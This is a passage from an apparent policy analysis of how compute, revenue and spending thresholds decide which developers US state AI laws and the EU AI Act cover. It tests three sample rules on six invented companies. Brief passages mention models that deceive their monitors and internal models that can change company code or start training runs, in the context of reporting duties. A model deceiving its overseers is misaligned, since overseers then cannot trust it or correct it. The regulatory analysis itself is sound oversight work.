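Ball and Ramakrishnan think existing law can deal with a developer that splits itself into several companies to avoid a threshold. American courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company that is only a shell, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies. Labour law can treat several businesses as one employer if the same people run them, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such methods to work especially well here because there are so few frontier companies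 that an attempt to split one would be obvious. This is convincing for a company as famous as OpenAI, but a less well-known developer might get away with it for a year or two, since courts usually step in only after someone has complained. It is safer for the statute itself to say that related companies count as one developer.

SB 53 counts affiliates together for revenue, but it does not clearly do the same for compute. Suppose one subsidiary pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company then uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, and on a literal reading neither company meets that definition. A court might well treat the two as one developer, but a drafter can avoid the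 question by counting affiliates' compute together.

An affiliate clause mainly burdens developers with powerful investors. The law firm Steptoe notes that a developer's affiliates under SB 53 could include major investors. The law defines affiliates by control, so ownership alone is not enough, but it does not say how large a stake amounts to control. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue has trained a frontier model, and an investment company with $3 billion in revenue owns 40 percent of the start-up and chooses three of its seven directors. If that is control, the investor's revenue puts the start-up in the upper tier, even though that revenue comes from unrelated businesses.

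This uncertainty might lead the investor to give up its board seats to stay clear of the clause, and it would then lose its best chance to ask about safety. A law could clearly define control as holding most of the votes or choosing most of the directors, but a parent company could then keep 49 percent of the votes and run the developer through a contract. American banking law is stricter and treats 25 percent of a class of voting shares as control. A reasonable compromise would presume control above 50 percent and let the regulator prove it below that.

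### Leaving training work out of the count

Developers calculate their own training compute, and some of the choices they make are open to honest disagreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that developers will use this freedom to keep their models just below a threshold. For example, training runs often fail partway, and the developer restarts from an earlier saved copy. Suppose a run fails after 7 × 10^25 operations, and the developer goes back to a copy saved at 3 × 10^25 and finishes with another 6 × 10^25. Its chips have done 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but only 9 × 10^25 of them contributed to the final model. The model is above the American threshold only if the 4 × 10^25 discarded operations count.

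SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward a model's total, which closes the most obvious loophole. Its definition does not mention failed runs. Counting only the work that shaped the final model is fairer, because the rest added nothing to its abilities, but a total that includes everything is easier to check because it should match the chip records. The statute or its regulations should specify which method applies, or developers will choose for themselves and two states may classify the same model differently.

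A developer might also put off its duties by saying that training is not finished. SB 53 deals with this by covering anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. Intent is hard to prove, but budgets and chip reservations are good evidence of it.

The drawback of counting planned computation is that a developer may prepare disclosures for a model that never reaches the threshold. It might reserve enough chips for 1.3 × 10^26 operations but stop at 6 × 10^25 because the results were disappointing. This matters little if the first duty is a short notice that the developer can withdraw, but it could be expensive if the law requires an audit before training begins.

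### Checking the figures

Developers still report their own compute figures. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to "trust but verify", but the transparency report that SB 53 requires does not include the amount of compute.

Some checks are already possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods by how close they are to working. To bill customers, cloud companies already record the chips each one uses, the hours they run and the power they draw. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. It was right 95 percent of the time in tests covering ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise the work. Chips that securely count their own operations would be harder to fool, but they could take up to four years to develop and another four to become common.

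Billing records could reveal that a developer has greatly understated its training compute. At half their top speed, H100 chips need about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. A developer that reports a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations should therefore have used about 45 million. If its cloud supplier billed it for 65 million, an auditor can ask how the other 20 million were used. The developer may have a good explanation, such as experiments or serving customers, so the bill is a reason to investigate but not proof of an understatement. A developer could also spread its work over several suppliers, or use its own chips, which produce no bill. The auditor would then have to combine the suppliers' records or check electricity readings, which don't show whether the power was used for AI training or for other computing, such as a climate simulation.

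Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that audits of this kind could burden companies and use up scarce government staff without making anyone safer. This is a fair objection to auditing every training run, but a weaker one to checking a few developers that report figures just below a threshold. A spending trigger would need audits too, because a company can argue about what counts as AI research.

The regulator, not the companies, must choose whom to check. Under the Illinois audit rule, a developer that has wrongly decided it is not large will not hire an auditor. Employees could help, since the engineers who run a developer's computers know roughly how much computing those machines did. But SB 53's whistleblower protection may leave those engineers out, because managing safety risks is not their job. A new law should protect anyone who reports that a company's figure is false.

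The fine also has to be large enough for the chance of being caught. If misreporting saves a developer S dollars, and the regulator catches it with probability p, a fine of F makes misreporting unprofitable on average when:

p × F > S

If staying in the lower tier saves $1 million a year and the regulator catches one false report in ten, the fine has to be more than $10 million to deter false reports. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove more than ten violations. The EU's maximum of at least €15 million would be enough. Fines that large would be unfair for an honest miscalculation, especially when the Commission accepts estimates that are off by 30 percent. A law could reserve them for developers that knew their figure was false or did not care whether it was true.

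## Updating thresholds and moving companies between tiers

A threshold that legislators set years earlier can put a developer in the wrong tier even if the developer counts its training compute accurately. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft of the California Report, favours thresholds but warns that fixed numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete. A law that allows the threshold to change also needs rules for companies that enter or leave a tier as a result.

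### How fast a fixed number drifts

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. *AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, projects that if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is also about a fourfold increase each year.

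Suppose the largest training run is exactly at the threshold today and the largest run grows by a factor of g every year. The number of years until it is k times the threshold is:

t = log k / log g

If the compute used for the largest training run starts at the threshold and quadruples each year, it will reach ten times the threshold in 20 months and 100 times in 40 months. A new model that barely crosses the threshold would then use 1 percent of the compute of the largest run, and few people in the field would call it a frontier model. If compute only doubled each year, reaching 100 times the threshold would take more than six and a half years.

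The number of covered models also rises. If developers release a series of models in which the largest uses 8 × 10^26 operations and each of the others uses half as much as the next largest, three of them exceed a threshold of 10^26. If each year's models use four times as much compute as the previous year's, five exceed it in the second year and seven in the third. If the older models stay in use, the total number covered rises from three to eight to 15.

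In June 2025, Epoch AI made a more realistic forecast based on projected spending on compute and how developers divide compute among models. It projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures include only notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or historically significant. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

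The actual number may be growing more slowly. In mid-2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* said that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, though the law firm did not list them. McCandlish's statement that most of the year's Claude models fell below that level also suggests slower growth. All such counts are rough. To find models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI had to search for ones with high enough test scores, and several developers had disclosed too little for it to estimate their models' compute directly.

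Revenue thresholds go out of date much more slowly than compute thresholds. At 3 percent annual inflation, a $500 million threshold will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. A legislature could reasonably review a revenue threshold every few years, but it needs to review a compute threshold every year.

### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

Growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise a compute threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations. Suppose that each year the compute used to train the leading model grows fourfold, while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability halves. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would be 1.6 × 10^27 if it tracked the leading model and 2.5 × 10^25 if it tracked the dangerous ability, a 64-fold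 difference.

The drafter has to say what the threshold is supposed to track. California's law tells officials to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to the clause reproduced on the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. This implies raising the threshold as the frontier advances. But the law is mainly about catastrophic risk, and a model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it is far behind the frontier.

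Raising the threshold with the frontier still has some merit. By 2029 officials will have seen many reports on models of that kind, so another one would teach them less, and hospitals and software companies may have improved their defences. Those are reasons to drop the expensive reports, but not the requirement to report that someone has stolen the model. A law could set a low threshold for incident reports and the short form, and a higher one that rises with the frontier for safety frameworks and audits.

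### Four ways to change the number

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature reviews a fixed number | California | Slow |
| A formula changes the number automatically | Dollar amounts in SB 1047 | The formula may follow the wrong thing |
| The law sets a fraction of the leader's compute | A tenth of the largest training run | Developers cannot know the number in advance |
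| A regulator amends the number | EU AI Act | Depends on the regulator's judgement and willingness to act |

The draft of the California Report called for thresholds that were "flexible and readily updated", as quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*. Early versions of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill to answer its opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, which only the legislature can adopt, as Future of Privacy Forum notes.

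The department collected public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August, the state's register of these reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community. It must also seek definitions that developers can apply early and easily and that outsiders can check, which favours keeping a numerical threshold over switching to tests of dangerous abilities.

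The procedure will be slow even if everyone agrees. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, a year after the department's report. By then the largest training run could have quadrupled again. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace with changes in training.

A formula can update a threshold without waiting for a new decision. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed, would have set a $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning and adjusted it every year for changes in California consumer prices. At 3 percent inflation, the threshold would have risen to about $11.6 million in five years. This would have kept its real value constant, but consumer prices include rent and groceries and are a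 poor guide to the cost of training an AI model.

A formula could instead raise the threshold at the rate compute is expected to grow, but that forecast might be wrong. If the threshold doubled every year while the compute used in the largest training run quadrupled, then after three years the threshold would be 8 times higher and the largest run 64 times larger. If the largest runs stopped growing, the threshold would soon exceed them and the law would exempt every developer.

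Tying the threshold to the leader's compute solves that problem. In the invented series of models, four use more than a tenth of the leader's compute every year, so the regulator would have about the same amount of work each time. But developers mostly keep their compute figures private, so they could not work out the threshold for themselves. A developer with a model trained on 8 × 10^25 operations would be covered if the largest run was 5 × 10^26, and would leave the tier when a rival reached 10^27, even though its own model had not changed.

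This method would work better if developers reported their largest runs to the regulator in confidence and the regulator published one threshold each January for the year. The threshold would still need a fixed upper limit, or a single enormous training run could raise it enough to exempt a dangerous model.

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, but the European Parliament or the Council of the European Union can block the change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act sets no formula for changing them, and cites a proposal to raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it periodically. With that increase, the Commission could have to designate many of the 2026 Claude models one by one.

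New York's arrangement is less clear. Its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the law, but DWT reports that from 2028 the department must send recommended updates to the governor and legislative leaders every year. This suggests the legislature meant to keep control of the main definitions. The department could probably decide whether a failed training run counts toward the 10^26 threshold, but it may not be able to change the threshold itself. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will make yearly recommendations from 2029, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

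### Who should hold the power

A regulator can act faster than a legislature, and the federal government's handling of new models in 2026 shows both the benefit and the danger of that speed. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare described these events as a "de facto" licensing system, and in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

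No legislature could have dealt with a particular model that quickly. But a developer planning a release cannot know whether officials will want to test its model first, because they have published no criteria. A rival cannot tell whether officials are treating both companies alike, and a court would have little to compare their decision with. Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train its model on them. They could still publish their criteria for choosing which models to test, such as an amount of compute or a score on a standard benchmark.

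California may also give its officials more power. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, compulsory independent testing and emergency orders to shut down a model. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue these ideas.

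Baseline standards for every company would make the lowest threshold unnecessary, at least for those duties. The power to shut down a model would need a clearer test than a disclosure duty does, because a company could lose its main product to a mistaken shutdown order, while a company wrongly placed in a disclosure tier has to write an unnecessary report.

For disclosure, a reasonable compromise is for the legislature to state the threshold's purpose and let the regulator change the number within limits. The regulator might be allowed to raise or lower it by up to a factor of four in a year, after publishing its evidence and taking comments for 60 days. The legislature could overturn the change. If a model needed urgent attention in the meantime, the regulator could designate it individually and give its reasons.

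The official who prosecutes violations should probably not also have the power to update thresholds. California's attorney general would have both decided whom SB 53 covered and sued the companies that broke it, which could reasonably have worried even companies that accepted the rest of the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would instead have had the Government Operations Agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models.

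SB 1047 also would have kept the original definition in force if the agency missed its first deadline, until the agency acted. Any law with a changing threshold should have a similar clause, because otherwise a late regulation could leave nobody covered. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's early choices about which companies to cover will shape how it manages AI risks for years, which is another reason to make a poor first threshold easy to correct.

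### Entering a tier

A developer usually gets some warning before it enters a tier. The state laws cover a developer from the start of a large enough training run, which it will have planned for months, and its monthly accounts will show revenue approaching $500 million. A developer that passes that figure in 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028. Illinois gives new large developers 90 days before the audit requirement begins, so this developer would have until the end of March.

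A company that comes under the law because the threshold has changed may get no warning. If a state lowered its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the law could cover models that companies had been selling for a year. Those companies should get a few months to write a safety framework, but they could start reporting incidents at once, since reporting takes little work unless something has gone wrong.

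The SEC's plan to wait for two consecutive years above a threshold would be too slow for AI. A developer whose revenue grew twelvefold a year could go from $600 million to $7.2 billion before the second year ended. The five years of relief that securities law gives some newly listed companies would be an even longer delay, and the leading models' compute could grow a thousandfold in that time.

It makes more sense to let a developer leave the upper tier only after two consecutive years with revenue below $500 million. Suppose a developer has revenue of $480 million in 2026, $510 million in 2027, $490 million in 2028 and $530 million in 2029. Under the state laws, it enters the upper tier in 2028, leaves in 2029 and returns in 2030. With the two-year test, it would stay in the tier from 2028 through 2030 and would not have to dismantle and rebuild its safety procedures. But a company in real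 decline would have to comply for an extra year, so the regulator should be able to release it early if it has stopped training and offering covered models.

### Leaving a tier while old models remain in use

A developer's revenue can fall while its models stay in use. Suppose a company earns $600 million in 2027 and $450 million in 2028. In January 2029 it no longer counts as a large developer under California law, and the state can no longer require the company to follow its own safety framework. Millions of people might still use the same model, and someone might still try to steal its weights.

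The state laws also differ in wording. California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model or begun to train one, so a company that stops training seems to remain one indefinitely. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains", so a company that had stopped training could argue that it was no longer covered, even if it still sold access to its old models. A court might reject that argument, but a drafter can prevent it by covering anyone who trains a frontier model or still offers one they trained.

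If a legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would stop being a frontier model under either definition. Its developer would no longer have to report if it deceived the people monitoring it. The amendment should specify which duties continue for models the law already covers. The table lists suggested start and end points for each duty.

| Duty | Begins after entry | Ends after exit |
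|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Immediately | When the developer withdraws the model |
| Protection of unreleased weights | Immediately | When the developer deletes or publishes the weights |
| Transparency report | With the next release | Immediately, for new models below the threshold |
| Safety framework | After 90 days | When the developer no longer uses or offers a covered model |
| Outside audit | Within a year | After a final audit |

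Illinois already applies this idea to audit reports. A large developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so it cannot destroy the report as soon as it withdraws the model.

Open-weight models need a different rule for when transparency duties end, because their developers cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. A duty that lasted as long as anyone used the model might never end. The law could instead require the developer to publish any serious faults it learns about within a fixed period after release, perhaps five years. Companies that host the model could take over reporting after that.

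## Three sample rules applied to six developers

Drafters can find many of a rule's flaws before it becomes law by testing it on a few difficult cases. The six developers below and all their figures are invented.

| Company | Largest training run (operations) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Closed laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | 500 million |
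| B. Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | None |
| C. Open-weight developer | 8 × 10^25 | $80 million | $150 million | Unknown |
| D. Companion app | None | $150 million | Very little | 30 million |
| E. Conglomerate | 5 × 10^24 | $200 billion | $3 billion | 200,000 |
| F. Laboratory with a secret model | 10^27 (internal), 9 × 10^25 (public) | $900 million | $5 billion | 4 million |

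The companion app offers AI friends, and many of its users are children. It runs on another company's model, so its owner is, strictly speaking, a deployer. The conglomerate uses AI mostly in its own factories and shops.

Whether a rule wrongly misses or catches a company depends on one's view of who should disclose what. Laboratories A, B and F have trained models above the American compute threshold, so they should disclose severe risks. The open-weight developer should at least test its model for dangerous abilities, because it can't recall the model after release. The closed laboratory and the companion app have enough users that they should disclose everyday errors. The conglomerate trained its largest model with half the compute of the EU's threshold, so a short form would be enough for now. People who are less worried about large models would judge some of these cases differently.

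### The rules and their results

The compute-and-revenue rule is a simplified version of the upper tier in the state laws. It covers a company that had more than $500 million in revenue last year and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it released the model. The spending rule, adapted from Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research last year.

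The combined rule separates duties about severe risks from duties about everyday use:

- A company must disclose severe risks if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, if one of its models reaches a set score on tests of dangerous abilities, or if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must run the tests.
- A company whose systems have at least ten million monthly users must disclose how people use them and what goes wrong, even if it did not train the model.
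- A company that has to make both kinds of disclosure must also let outsiders check them.

| Company | Compute and revenue | Spending | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Closed laboratory | Covered | Covered | Risk and use disclosure, outside checking |
| B. Laboratory with no product | Not covered | Covered | Risk disclosure |
| C. Open-weight developer | Not covered | Not covered | Tests, then risk disclosure if the score is high enough |
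| D. Companion app | Not covered | Not covered | Use disclosure |
| E. Conglomerate | Not covered | Covered | Risk disclosure |
| F. Laboratory with a secret model | Covered | Covered | Risk disclosure |

### Compute and revenue

This rule doesn't cover any company it shouldn't, but it misses the laboratory with no product, the open-weight developer and the companion app. Rules that join two conditions with "and" tend to miss companies they should cover, because each extra condition can only remove companies.

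The laboratory with no product would be in the lower tier of the state laws. Since it never releases a model, it would have little to disclose except certain serious incidents. The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft, would exempt the laboratory from even the draft's own lower tier, which starts at $50 million in revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

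The open-weight developer's model is only 20 percent below the compute threshold, and other people could make it more capable after downloading it. They could fine-tune it or give it more computing power when it answers. They could also reuse parts of it or enlarge it, techniques in work by Pistillo and Villalobos that Ansari cites. California's legislators knew their law might miss such developers. The text of SB 53 in AGORA includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require another law.

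The rule covers the laboratory with a secret model, but under California's version of the duties the public would learn little about either of its models. The laboratory needs no transparency report for the internal model, because it hasn't released it, or for the public model, because training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. Its safety framework would have to address internal use, but only the state would see the quarterly summaries of internal risks.

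Those summaries may not be enough. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use internal versions of their models that comply with any request. Companies may also let these models change company code or start training runs, which outside customers cannot do. Neither California's law nor New York's defines what counts as using a model "extensively" inside a company, or which changes to a model require a new disclosure between summaries. If the laboratory retrained its secret model every week, the model could change 13 times before the next summary was due.

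Other laws might not cover the secret model. Kwon and Casper find that the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act could be enforced only once a company releases a system. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's law does not clearly cover internal models. A drafter who wants to include internal models should therefore say so in the definition.

### Research spending

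The spending rule covers all three laboratories with very large models. It misses the open-weight developer and the companion app, and wrongly includes the conglomerate.

Whether the conglomerate is covered depends on what counts as AI research. The sample statute in Ball and Ramakrishnan counts only work on models trained on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks. Suppose the conglomerate spends $2.4 billion of its $3 billion on narrower systems, such as warehouse robots and sales forecasts. That leaves $600 million of general-purpose research, which is too little for the statute to cover the company. But the company would decide how to label each project, and relabelling $500 million of the narrower work as general-purpose would put it over the threshold.

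There is still a case for monitoring the conglomerate. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million, less than 4 percent of its AI budget, so it could become a frontier developer within months if its managers chose to. That justifies asking it for a short form every year, but not for a safety framework about a model it has not built.

Omitting the companion app is a mistake only if the spending rule is meant to address everyday harms. If the rule is meant to address catastrophic risk, disclosure should come from the company that trained the app's model. The rule does not specify which kind of harm it covers, so its drafter would have to decide that before judging whether the omission matters.

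### Combined triggers

Under the combined rule, all six companies disclose useful information, but the rule still wrongly catches the conglomerate and doesn't require outside checks of two laboratories that should have them.

In these cases, the spending condition adds only the conglomerate, because the three laboratories already exceed 10^26 operations. But removing the condition would be risky. If better methods let developers build the same models with a fifth of the computation, the closed laboratory would need only 6 × 10^25 operations and the laboratory with no product only 4 × 10^25. Both would fall below the compute threshold, but the spending condition would still cover them. It would be better to keep the condition and count only spending on general-purpose research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do.

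The open-weight developer has to run the tests because its model exceeds 10^25 operations. If the model scores low, the developer doesn't have to disclose anything further about its risks. If the model scores high, the developer has to disclose the risks before release, while it can still keep the weights private. This seems fair for a company with $80 million in revenue, if the required tests are affordable.

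The number of people using the open-weight model is harder to establish. Suppose the companion app runs on a downloaded copy. The regulator would learn that the model reaches at least 30 million people only if the app's owner had to report which model it uses. After that report, the developer would have to disclose known faults in the model, and the app's owner would have to disclose how its users are affected. If the model had also scored high on the tests of dangerous abilities, the developer would need outside checking.

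The companion app has its own duties because it has more than ten million users. Representative Daniel Didech's Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also sets separate duties for frontier developers and large chatbot providers. A provider is large if its chatbot has at least a million monthly users, children are likely to use it, and the company and its affiliates have at least $25 million in yearly revenue. The companion app easily meets all three conditions, so its owner would have to publish a plan for managing risks to children.

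But Didech's bill defines a child safety risk as a risk from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the developer itself operates. The companion app's owner is not a frontier developer, so the bill, read literally, would require the owner to publish a plan for managing risks that by definition it cannot have. The definition should cover any model that a large provider uses in its chatbot.

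Outside checking is the weakest part of the combined rule. Only the closed laboratory would certainly have to undergo it. The laboratory with a secret model has trained the largest model of the six, but its four million users are too few to trigger the use duties, and the laboratory with no product has no users. Reserving scarce auditors for companies with many users makes sense for everyday errors but not for severe risks.

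Real laws and proposals do better here. Illinois would require audits of the closed laboratory and the laboratory with a secret model, because its criteria are compute and revenue, not the number of users. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would also include the laboratory with no product, because high research spending can substitute for revenue. It would exclude the conglomerate, whose model is below the proposal's compute threshold. Under the proposal, companies' risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones, and an independent evaluator would publish a view on whether the company's reasoning was sound. The proposal would still miss the open-weight developer and the companion app.

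The combined rule could borrow from this by requiring outside audits of any model that reaches the set score on dangerous abilities, however few people use it. There is little experience to draw on, since DLA Piper (2026) reports only plans beyond Illinois. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea, and the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the auditors.

### Moving one threshold

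Each row of this table changes one number and leaves the rest of the rule alone.

| Rule | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue | Revenue from $500 million to $1 billion | The laboratory with a secret model drops out |
| Compute and revenue | Compute from 10^26 to 10^25 | No new company, but the secretive laboratory's public model needs a report |
| Spending | $1 billion to $2.5 billion | The laboratory with no product drops out |
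| Spending | $1 billion to $100 million | The open-weight developer comes in |
| Combined | Users from 10 million to 45 million | The companion app drops out |
| Combined | Users from 10 million to 1 million | The laboratory with a secret model needs outside checking |
| Combined | Compute that requires tests, from 10^25 to 10^26 | The open-weight developer no longer has to test |

Drafters cannot fix some mistakes by adjusting a threshold and have to change what the rule counts instead. No revenue threshold will cover a laboratory that has no revenue. Lowering the first rule's compute threshold does not cover the open-weight developer, because its revenue is also too low. Raising the spending threshold to exclude the conglomerate would first exclude the laboratory with no product, which spends $1 billion less.

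The increase in SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million affects none of these six companies, but doubling the threshold to $1 billion would exempt the company with the largest model.

### A checklist for a proposed rule

1. What harm is the disclosure meant to reduce, and does the trigger rise with that harm? If there are two kinds of harm, the rule probably needs two triggers.
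2. Can a company tell which tier it is in before it trains or launches anything? The June 2026 executive order on frontier models set no compute threshold and, according to Crowell & Moring, left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.
3. Can anyone outside the company check the figure, and does a company that claims to be exempt have to tell the regulator why?
4. Where the rule says "and", which dangerous company meets only one of the conditions? Where it says "or", which harmless one does?
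5. Does it cover models that a company never releases, and systems built on someone else's model?
6. Which affiliates, users and training runs count together?
7. Would the required documents help the people who are at risk, or someone acting for them?
8. Can officials bring in a dangerous company that the numbers miss? The EU has a scientific panel that can issue alerts about models below its thresholds, as Bommasani and colleagues note.
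9. Who can change the threshold, how quickly, and can they replace the trigger itself if it stops working? Brundage and colleagues consider the ability to change a threshold essential for any rule that requires audits.
10. What happens to the list of covered companies if each number is doubled or halved?
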